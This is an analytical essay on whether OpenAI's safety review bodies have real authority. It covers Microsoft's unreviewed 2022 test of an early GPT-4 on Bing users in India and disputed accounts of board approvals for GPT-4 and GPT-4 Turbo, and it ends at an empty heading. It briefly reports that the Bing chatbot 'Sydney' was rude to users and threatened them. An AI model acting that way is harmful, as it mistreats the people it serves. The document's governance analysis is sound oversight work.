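# OpenAI's safety review bodies and whether they carry real authority

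## What gives a safety review body authority

Three bodies have had the job of reviewing new AI models for safety at OpenAI. The deployment safety board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft with processes dating from 2021, is responsible for checking the most advanced models before they first reach users. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of OpenAI staff who review evaluations of a model's risks and make recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of OpenAI's board of directors, which formed it in May 2024. All three exist so that someone outside the team building a model looks at its dangers before the company goes ahead. It is much less clear whether any of them can stop something the company's leaders want to do.

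A company that has trained a new model must decide whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards. A review body reads the test results, asks what could go wrong and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats the release decision as one of the most important points at which to intervene, since the company can still find flaws and stop if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Limited tests with real users and internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company before its public release, are also worth reviewing because they can do harm.

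OpenAI has three kinds of review body. A gate must approve a release before it can go ahead, and the DSB is one, at least on paper. An advisory group makes recommendations and leaves the decision to somebody else. The SAG works this way under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on measuring severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. According to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), the policy makes the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and whether the safeguards suffice. A committee of directors, such as the SSC, ranks above management because a board can replace senior executives.

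Each kind of review body has a typical weakness. Staff hear things early and know how the company works, but senior management can disband an internal group at will, and its members have little protection if they argue for something unpopular. Directors have more standing but know less, since many work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues point out, they rely on information from management. A review gate works only if somebody submits the model for review.

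### OpenAI's structure in brief

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research and products. The subsidiary at first capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the value of the original holding, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The recapitalisation of October 2025 removed the cap, renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, and made the for-profit a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which has a legal duty to advance a stated mission as well as earn profits.

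The OpenAI Foundation controls the company without owning most of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares when the recapitalisation closed, but special voting rights let it appoint all of the company's directors and replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its oversight extends to the company. The two boards are largely the same people. At the closing, every Foundation director, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, was also to sit on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Kolter attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, to its board and to the SSC. He is also only an observer at the company.

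Microsoft invests in OpenAI and also deploys its models. It had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, and held about 27% of the company after the recapitalisation. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* reports that Microsoft also has the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032. A model can therefore reach the public through Microsoft's products, and a review rule that covered only OpenAI's own launches would miss those releases.

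### Formal and real authority

It is fairly easy to check what a company has written down about safety review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a number of developers on naming a person responsible for each risk, having a management-level risk committee and setting out how the company makes go/no-go decisions. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, gets 0% for the first, 90% for the second and 75% for the third. Its committee consists of four of its own senior staff, including the general counsel, and reading the framework cannot settle whether they would hold back a model that their chief executive wanted to ship.

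In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their account, real authority depends on who knows what. One of their examples is a board of directors and its management.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for her. They face several projects that look alike at first. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. If the principal has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent has learned them, she approves his proposal, because his favourite will on average do her some good, while an uninformed choice could do her serious harm. If neither has learned them, no project goes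 ahead.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two kinds of authority can differ. A safety committee is the principal and management is the agent. The committee has a 0.2 probability of learning the relevant facts for itself, and management has an independent probability of 0.9.

| Who has learned the facts | Share of cases | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Committee and management | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | The committee decides |
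| Committee only | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | The committee decides |
| Management only | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | The committee approves management's proposal |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Nothing goes ahead |

The committee has formal authority in every case but real authority in 20% of them. Management has real authority in 72% of cases, even though it has no formal authority.

How much this matters depends on how often the committee and management want the same thing. If they do half the time, the committee overrules management in 9% of cases, half of the 18% in which both know the facts. In 36% of cases, half of the 72%, it approves something it would not have approved had it known more. Nobody has broken a rule in those cases, and the minutes would not reveal a problem.

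Aghion and Tirole write the principal's expected payoff as

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the principal's chance of learning the facts and e the agent's, B is what her preferred project is worth to her, α is the fraction of that value she can expect when the agent chooses, and g(E) is what her own inquiries cost her. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example cuts the uninformed mistakes from 36% to 27%, if management goes on looking just as hard. It may not. In the model an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so closer oversight costs some initiative. Aghion and Tirole are careful to confine this to new problems, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Where both sides already know what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, closer checking simply improves behaviour. A safety committee has work of both sorts. Judging an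 unfamiliar model is a new problem; finding out whether a team skipped a required review is ordinary policing.

### Where a safety committee differs from the model

Aghion and Tirole assume that no action is taken when nobody knows the facts, so the 8% of cases where that happens end in inaction. At a company with a launch date, the default may be to release. If a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, it will also go ahead when neither side knows the facts.

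In the model, approval is also fairly harmless for an ignorant principal, since she never does worse with the agent's project than with no project. Safety committees exist because a project can be worse than none. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the plausible projects would do the principal real damage. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her that his proposal is not that one. A veto is therefore useful even to a committee that knows nothing, because it forces disclosure. But this works only if the committee can check the evidence, so management's word that an AI model is safe would not be enough.

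The largest misfit, to my mind the obvious one in any other setting too, would be the source of the committee's knowledge.

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the principal investigates for herself, but part-time directors get most of their facts from the people they oversee. An extension of the model shows that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's does better by withholding information that would make her inquiries easier. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, find the same problem between chief executives and boards. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also closer monitoring, so he may tell an independent board less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a later model in which boards become less friendly as information becomes easier for them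 to acquire.

These theories are about shareholder value, and the case for friendly boards does not apply directly to a committee whose main job is oversight. Adams and Ferreira find that the chief executive's dilemma disappears when one body advises and another monitors. The theories still suggest that independent members of such a committee may control very little if they cannot get the facts on their own.

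Authority also depends on whether orders are obeyed. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent carries out the principal's decision. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník, 2006) drops that assumption. In its model, the agent can ignore an order, and the principal can respond only by dismissing him. Her orders then work only if replacing him costs her less than she expects to gain from a successor, and if he cares more about keeping his job than about getting his way now. If either condition fails, she may have to leave the decision to him even if he knows no more than she does. A committee that cannot dismiss anyone has to rely on the full board's power to do so.

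Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assert in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so only the top of an organization has formal authority. In their account, everyone below has power through promises that the boss finds worthwhile to keep. An internal safety group is in that position whenever leadership can overrule it.

Authority also depends on having time to investigate. When Aghion and Tirole add a deadline to their model, a shorter one leads to a more cursory investigation and more rubber-stamping. They remark that directors who wait for the finished documents to get involved usually have to accept them. A principal can still intervene after a launch, but because this is difficult, it will do so only when the loss looks large.

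### Seven tests

The theory and the experience of other companies' review bodies suggest seven things to ask about any such body.

- *Trigger.* Which models, features or tests must go to review, and who applies the rule? A body has no influence over what never reaches it. Axon, which makes tasers, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.
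- *Power.* Can the body only advise, or can it delay a release or veto it? Delay is worth more than it sounds, because it gives an uninformed body time to learn the facts. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal body's decisions legally binding.
- *Membership.* Who appoints the members, who can remove them, and do they gain from the launch they are judging? Schuett and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to remove members over the substance of their decisions, since reviewers who fear removal may hold back.
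- *Reporting line.* To whom do the reviewers answer, and who receives their findings? Staff who answer to the executive in charge of a launch have a reason to soften bad news, and directors cannot act on a warning that stops at that executive's desk.
- *Information.* Does the body find things out for itself, or does it depend on management? Schuett and colleagues list ways in which a company can mislead its reviewers, on purpose or not: it can withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents.
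- *Consequence of a bypass.* What happens when a release or test goes ahead without a review that the rules required? If the people responsible lose nothing, the review is in effect voluntary.
- *A record outsiders can see.* Can anybody outside the company learn what went to review, what the body decided and whether the company complied? Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates drop proposals they expect to lose. A body that has never refused anything may be powerless, or so strong that nobody brings it a bad proposal, and the count alone cannot tell an outsider which.

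## The joint deployment safety board and the 2022 test of GPT-4 in India

The deployment safety board (DSB) is supposed to approve models before they are deployed, which on paper makes it the strongest of the three bodies. In late 2022, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India without the board's review. Microsoft at first denied that the test involved an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it did. No one has reported serious harm from the test or consequences for those responsible.

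### The design Microsoft described

The fullest public description of the board seems to be two paragraphs in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft wrote the document after the British government, ahead of its AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023, asked companies about nine areas of safety practice. It dates the board's processes to 2021 and presents them as a step the two companies took before any law or outside commitment required it. OpenAI develops its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and a joint review could cover both companies' releases.

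The two companies agreed that models reaching certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, must go to review "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment ordinarily means building a model into a product or passing it on to customers. Unlike a rule that depends on product launches, this one should catch a powerful new model that a company adds to an existing product without a new launch. However, somebody must measure what the model can do before anyone knows whether it has crossed a threshold, and the people best placed to measure it are employed by the companies that want to release it.

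Staff at both companies then prepare detailed written evidence, drawing on Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The documents record how the companies identified, measured and tried to reduce the risks. They cover adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and third-party evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the companies to judge when outsiders are needed. The review also includes discovering what the model can do, so it is meant to go beyond checking paperwork, but Microsoft does not explain how much testing the board can order itself.

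Microsoft then runs a second review on its own. This review examines the model inside a particular product, where engineers can add filters and other safeguards and measure whether they work. The sequence makes sense because a model can be acceptable in one product and dangerous in another. The Responsible AI Council, the senior body that Microsoft convenes for difficult decisions, also belongs to Microsoft alone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired the council together in 2023. OpenAI has a say over the model but, on this account, much less over what Microsoft does with it.

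Microsoft used Bing Chat, the chatbot it added to its search engine in February 2023, to illustrate its approach. Microsoft and OpenAI staff first tested the underlying model together. A team of experts then tested the product in numerous rounds before a limited preview. Microsoft developed new measures for harmful answers, answers without support in a source, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. It released the product in stages, filtered the output, and capped the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift. Microsoft's account does not include the India test, although that test had taken place about a year earlier on the same search engine, with an early version of the same model.

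The joint board's design has one advantage over a committee of part-time directors. Two companies with their own engineers look at the same AI model, and each can check what the other tells it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board should have a fairly high chance of knowing the facts. That helps only if the AI model reaches the board, and if the two companies do not want the launch so badly that neither asks awkward questions.

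### Members, votes and sanctions

Neither company appears to have disclosed who sits on the board, how many seats each company holds, what thresholds trigger a review or how the board reaches decisions. There is no public list of its decisions, only Microsoft's statement that the board had reviewed several frontier (most advanced) models, including GPT-4. The companies have also not explained what happens if either company goes ahead without the board's approval.

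The missing decision rule matters because it affects how often the board would block a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company's representatives would object to a doubtful release 30% of the time, independently of each other. The board would stop 51% of such releases (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) if one company's objection were enough, but 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if both had to object. The same members, with the same evidence and misgivings, would be more than five times as likely to block a release if one objection were enough. In practice the two figures would be closer together, because both companies earn money from the same models and their objections would not be independent.

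Brad Smith has come closest to describing how the board decides. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, Senator John Hickenlooper asked him how Microsoft checks its Copilot assistants before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Smith said that OpenAI has its own internal process, followed by the joint board, "where we decide together whether something is safe to deploy". Taken literally, this means both companies must agree, so either could refuse. But it is one spoken sentence, in answer to a question about something else, and it doesn't cover what happens if the companies disagree.

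Smith added that Microsoft also has an internal deployment safety board, which reviews applications. If a Microsoft executive says that the deployment safety board cleared a product, the executive may mean this internal board, on which OpenAI has no seat.

At the same hearing, both companies showed little interest in having an outside authority do this job. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about government rules that would require approval before release, Altman called the prospect "disastrous" and Smith warned that such rules would slow innovation. Microsoft's tone had changed since its 2023 paper, which supported a licensing regime for the most capable models. A company can consistently favour private review and oppose public review. But the companies set up and staff the private board and can dissolve it, so its authority depends on their willingness to obey it. What they did when one of them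 disobeyed it therefore matters a good deal.

### The board after 2023

Smith used the present tense, so his testimony is good evidence that the board was operating in May 2025. Later evidence is hard to find. OpenAI tends to emphasize its own bodies. Its February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments attributed its "structured oversight and decision making" to the Safety Advisory Group and then discussed the Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2025). When the two companies revised their partnership in October 2025, they published a summary of terms that covers intellectual property, purchases of computing power and how to verify a claim of human-level AI, but does not mention the joint board.

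Microsoft has meanwhile developed a process that does not depend on OpenAI. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets out when the company tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Microsoft screens the models during and after the first stage of training, after later training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. A model that scores high on these tests for dangerous abilities gets a deeper assessment and a rating of low, medium, high or critical risk. Microsoft promises to lower a high or critical rating before release, and to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough.

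The framework discloses much more about its triggers than either company has about those of the joint board. It publishes its risk levels and lists what leads to a screening. One trigger is that a law on frontier models covers the model, and the framework names the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California and New York. Another is that Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned a model, which means training a finished model further with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know that figure for another company's model, it assumes 10^25 operations, so the trigger is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

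A product team that took an OpenAI model, adjusted it lightly and put it into a search engine would fall far below that threshold, and the fine-tuning rule would not require the model to be screened. The framework's rules on what to test and when do not mention the joint board. The board may still review OpenAI's models as before, and Microsoft may have seen no reason to describe it in a document about its own responsibilities. Or the two companies may have let it lapse as they have grown apart. The public evidence does not show which is true, even though the board is meant to reassure the public.

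### What Microsoft tested in India

Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that "Sydney" was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. GPT-4's initial training ended in August 2022, according to its system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. Any test of GPT-4 on the Indian public must therefore have happened around then or later, as part of a trial that had already been running for nearly two years.

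On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Bing chatbot called Sydney. The user wrote that the chatbot had become rude and, when the user threatened to report it, had insisted that nobody would listen. The complaint drew little notice until people found it again in February 2023, after Microsoft had launched the new Bing and journalists had published long conversations in which the chatbot, still using the name Sydney, insulted and threatened them.

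The complaint shows that a chatbot called Sydney was talking to members of the public in India and behaved much as the February version did, but it cannot show whether GPT-4 produced the answers. Microsoft told The Verge how the trial had begun in 2020 but not which model it was running two years later. The statement may have been accurate, but it would have left readers thinking that the Indian chatbot had nothing to do with OpenAI's newest model.

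The allegation that Microsoft had skipped a review became public on 4 June 2024, in a New York Times article by Kevin Roose about current and former OpenAI employees who were calling for more whistleblower protection. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on AI governance at OpenAI until that spring. He told the Times that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. People had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

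Kokotajlo said he had heard most of this from others. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, rejected the account, telling the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved that release.

Microsoft reversed itself after the article appeared. In the amended version, the company says that Bing had run a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Shaw said the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

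Accounts give different dates for Microsoft's confirmation, probably because the company confirmed two different things. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft announced that the new Bing, launched in February, was running on that model. It did not mention the earlier trial in India. The confirmation about India, which is the one relevant to whether the test bypassed the board, came only after the Times had published the denial in June 2024, some eighteen months after the test.

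The central facts are well established because Microsoft, which had good reason to deny skipping a safety review, first denied the facts behind the allegation and then withdrew its denial. It has not said how many people took part in the trial, how long it lasted or how much the early version of GPT-4 differed from the finished one. Early versions of language models often have fewer safeguards than the released product, so the use of an early version is not in itself reassuring.

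Shaw also mentions a predecessor to the board, which suggests that the DSB did not yet exist in its later form in early 2023, but Microsoft's 2023 paper dates the joint board's processes to 2021. Both can be true if the processes came first and the companies later renamed the body or changed its members. Microsoft has not explained this, so it is unclear exactly which rules applied in the autumn of 2022.

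### How OpenAI's directors found out

OpenAI's board of directors, which was legally in charge of the organisation, did not learn of the test from the company's leaders, according to an extract from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* published in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, brought it up during a board meeting of about six hours in the winter of 2022. As one of the independent directors was leaving, an employee stopped them in the hallway and mentioned the test.

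The New Yorker's April 2026 article matches this account and identifies the director as Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018. The magazine reports that the employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India, and that Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter had been more or less ignored.

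These accounts agree closely, but both may come from the same few former directors and employees. OpenAI's leaders might have stayed silent to conceal the test, because they thought it too small to mention, or because they didn't know all the details. At that meeting, the directors discussed whether the joint safety board had approved several features of GPT-4. This makes the innocent explanations somewhat harder to accept, because anyone who knew that Microsoft had just tested the same model without the safety board's review would have had an obvious chance to mention it.

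McCauley described the wider problem in a video deposition, parts of which the jury heard on 7 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reports that she said OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. She also described resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on his behaviour. McCauley voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and resigned after he returned, so she is not a neutral witness. However, no one seems to have contradicted her account of how the news reached her.

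OpenAI staff knew the approval was missing and called it a "breach" among themselves, but the reporting line failed to bring this to the directors. One director found out because an employee happened to meet her in a corridor. The joint board had no known duty to tell the directors when someone bypassed it. If the only way to reach them was through the chief executive, they would hear about a bypass only when he chose to tell them.

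The safety board approved the tests afterwards, if Microsoft's later account is right. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, within about three months of the forum complaint. No account mentions a sanction against Microsoft, a published investigation or a change in the rules. Microsoft wrote in its 2023 paper that the companies "continue to learn from, and refine" the board's process, which may or may not refer to lessons from India. The directors dismissed Altman almost a year after the test, but their complaint by then was a general loss of trust, and it would be wrong to treat the dismissal as the penalty for a missed review.

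### Whose failure it was

The simplest reading is that Microsoft broke a rule it had agreed to. The employee who spoke to McCauley evidently saw it that way, and so did Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Campbell testified at the Musk trial, on the day the court heard McCauley's deposition, that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (May 2026).

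Microsoft's behaviour in 2024 also suggests that the test required the board's approval. If the test had been exempt, Microsoft would probably have said so to the Times. Instead, Shaw denied that the test had used an OpenAI model. After Microsoft conceded that it had, the company stressed that the board had approved the tests later, which would have been pointless if they did not need review. This evidence is not conclusive, since a spokesman may have had bad information from the engineers, but it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft being confident that the rule did not apply.

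OpenAI's role in the test is less clear. It supplied the model, and its staff worked closely with the Bing team. If someone in OpenAI's management knew about the test and didn't object, then OpenAI shares responsibility with Microsoft for the breach, because neither company insisted on following their joint rule.

A more charitable reading is that nobody was sure whether a small trial counted as a release. Companies constantly run experiments on a fraction of their users, and a team that changes the model in an existing test may not think it is releasing anything. Microsoft also regards limited releases as a safety measure. Its 2023 paper lists the gradual release of Bing Chat among the steps that reduced risk, because problems would be found before most people had access, and its 2026 framework recommends sharing a model with selected users first for similar reasons. An engineer who thought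 this way could have seen the Indian trial as part of the safety work and the formal review as its last step.

Disputes over what triggers the safety board's review continued after the India test. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Such disputes arise more easily when the thresholds are secret and nobody outside can check who is right.

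Still, the published wording is hard to reconcile with an exemption for trials. It describes review before a model's first release or downstream deployment, triggered by what the model can do, regardless of how many people use it. An early GPT-4 answering members of the public through a Microsoft search engine looks like a deployment in the ordinary sense, and the companies did send GPT-4 to the board. The one difficulty with this reading is that the wording dates from October 2023, about a year after the test. The companies could have tightened it in the meantime, perhaps because of the test in India. Only the 2022 rules would resolve this, and neither company has released them.

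The confusion would explain only why the test started, not why so little happened once people knew about it. The more persuasive explanation is that the board could not bind Microsoft. In Marino and colleagues' model, orders rest on the threat of dismissal, and a joint board cannot dismiss one of the two companies that created it. OpenAI could in theory have withheld its next model or threatened to end the partnership. But it was training its models on Microsoft's computers, and in 2023 Microsoft put another $10 billion into the company. Both companies must have known that a threat to end the partnership over a small trial would not be believable.

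The launch of the new Bing offers some support. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine. Microsoft went ahead, so if the report is accurate, OpenAI had doubts about the model but could not get its partner to wait.

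However, the doubts were a warning rather than a veto, and they may have come from OpenAI managers or engineers outside the joint board. Shaw maintained that the board's predecessor had approved the early 2023 release. If so, OpenAI's representatives presumably agreed to a launch that made their colleagues uneasy. There is no known case of Microsoft going ahead after the board refused permission. Kokotajlo described a board that learned of the test and did not try to stop what came next. That could be because its members knew they would lose or because they honestly thought the chatbot was safe enough, and outsiders cannot tell which.

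These readings are compatible. Microsoft most likely failed to follow a rule that covered the test, some vagueness about limited trials may have made that easier, and OpenAI had no means of penalizing its partner and little desire to do so. The weakness in the board's design was that violations had no consequences. A clearer definition of "release" would have removed an excuse, but the board still would have had no way to enforce its decisions.

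Approving the test afterwards may have been a sensible way to regularise a mistake, and a late review is better than none because it can still uncover a problem before the wider launch. But it cannot prevent harm from the test itself. Product teams also learn that skipping the board means only some paperwork later. A team with a deadline would then have reason to run its test first and seek approval afterwards, particularly if it expects the board to say yes.

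Campbell testified that she thought the model posed little risk. Her concern was the precedent, because as AI systems become more powerful, a company needs safety procedures that it knows people will reliably follow. Safety reviews should arguably be proportionate to risk, since treating every small experiment like a major launch would use up reviewers' time on trivial cases. This would be a stronger defence of the test in India if someone had decided beforehand that it was low-risk and needed no full review, which would have been a way of applying the rule. As far as anyone has shown, the risk was judged to be small only afterwards.

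By 2024 Campbell belonged to OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for AI with general human-level abilities. She left after OpenAI decided to dissolve the team at the end of that year. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products while she was there. Musk's lawyers, who had an interest in showing OpenAI's safety record at its worst, called her as a witness. But her account of the Indian test is milder than it could have been, and it agrees with what Microsoft had conceded two years earlier on the main fact, the missing review.

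Neither company has publicly answered her argument about precedent. Microsoft's replies dealt with which model it had used and when the board had approved the tests. OpenAI responded to the Times in 2024 with a general statement that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems. At the Senate hearing in 2025, shortly after Smith had described the joint board, Altman said he was "very proud" of OpenAI's safety record on the whole, though the company had not been perfect, and he did not mention India.

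## What OpenAI's board was told about approvals for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

At a board meeting in December 2022, as OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, Altman assured the directors that the deployment safety board (DSB) had approved a range of the model's features, according to The New Yorker's April 2026 article. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined OpenAI's board in 2021, asked to see the documents and learned that the DSB had approved neither fine-tuning, which would let customers train the model further for their own purposes, nor the model's use as a personal assistant.

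This assurance and Altman's reported claim to Mira Murati that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review helped persuade the directors to dismiss him in November 2023.

### The December 2022 approvals

Keach Hagey's book gives a similar account of the meeting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the published extract, reports that Altman told the directors the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. This is consistent with the two unapproved features reported in The New Yorker, but Toner may well be the original source of both accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

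McCauley has supported the story in a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial. A lawyer asked her whether Altman's statement that the DSB had approved all three enhancements was among the incidents behind his dismissal. "Yes, that was a factor," she replied, according to the transcript quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). She was agreeing to the lawyer's wording and did not describe the meeting herself. No minutes or recording of the meeting appear to be public, so accounts of Altman's exact words depend on the directors' memories.

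Altman may have made an innocent mistake, either because he thought that a review still under way had finished or because he repeated what somebody on his staff told him. But the directors had other reasons to be suspicious. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She added that she "was used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about the launch. The directors also learned of the Indian test from an employee in a hallway, and of the missing approvals from papers that Toner had to ask for.

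The problem was how the DSB's decisions reached the board. Nobody has reported that OpenAI released either feature before the DSB approved it, so this was not a bypass like the test in India. But if a chief executive assures directors that a review is complete, they have little reason to look further, and a mistaken assurance can do as much damage as a dishonest one. Toner's check took little effort and it worked, but it depended on a part-time director doubting the chief executive enough to ask for paperwork. If the DSB had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they would not have needed Altman's word.

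A genuine approval might also have meant less than the directors supposed. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Her testimony suggests that in the safety board's early years, even a model with every approval had passed a fairly rough examination.

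### The claim about GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could work with much longer documents. OpenAI announced it on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. By Murati's account, Altman told her that the legal department had decided the model did not have to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. Kwon replied on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

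It was reasonable to ask whether a revised version of GPT-4 needed its own review. The DSB's rules came from an arrangement between two companies, so a lawyer might be a sensible person to interpret them. The blogger thezvi believes that Altman's conduct merited dismissal, but writes in *OpenAI #12* that not sending this model to the DSB was "not crazy". He objects to the misreporting of the lawyer's opinion. Misreporting a legal opinion is a particularly effective way around a review, since most colleagues will not argue with the legal department about what the rules require.

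The most direct evidence is Murati's deposition, which the court showed on video at the Musk trial on 6 May 2026. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No". She described a "misalignment" between Altman's account and another man's, and said she had confirmed they were "not the same thing". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether she had found Altman candid and honest by the autumn of 2023.

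Kwon's Slack message is the best evidence because he wrote it at the time, without a lawsuit in mind. It shows that he did not recognise the opinion Altman had attributed to him, but not exactly what Altman told Murati, or whether Kwon had earlier made a looser remark that Altman read too much into.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was then its chief scientist and a director, passed the claim to the independent directors in a 52-page memo in the autumn of 2023. He headed one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him under oath in October 2025, Sutskever conceded that every screenshot in that section had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge",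 which he now regarded as a reason to investigate further.

McCauley agreed that the GPT-4 Turbo claim was a factor in the dismissal and explained that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Her testimony and the memo both go back to Murati, so they add little independent evidence of what Altman said.

Murati is still a fairly strong witness. She took part in the conversation, checked it with Kwon at the time and repeated her account under oath. She also wanted Altman back after his dismissal, so it is unlikely that she was plotting against him. However, she now runs a rival AI company. Altman may sincerely have misunderstood Kwon, but her evidence that Kwon had not given the opinion is hard to dismiss.

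Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. If so, the attempt to exempt the model failed, and the DSB reviewed it because one senior executive would not take the chief executive's word. Murati was better placed to do this than most employees, because she could ask Kwon directly and had enough standing to send the model to review regardless of what Altman had told her.

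Musk's lawyers described the episode differently to their expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School. According to Piedmont Exedra, one of them, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case.

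The fee is a reason for some caution, but the assumption is the bigger problem. The jury had heard a day earlier that Murati had sent the model to the DSB, so Schizer's opinion about a release without review applies to something that, on the best evidence, did not happen. His view that directors should not tolerate a false statement about whether review is required still applies if Murati is right. A lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need such knowledge to judge what directors owe a nonprofit, which seems correct.

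### Altman's and OpenAI's answers

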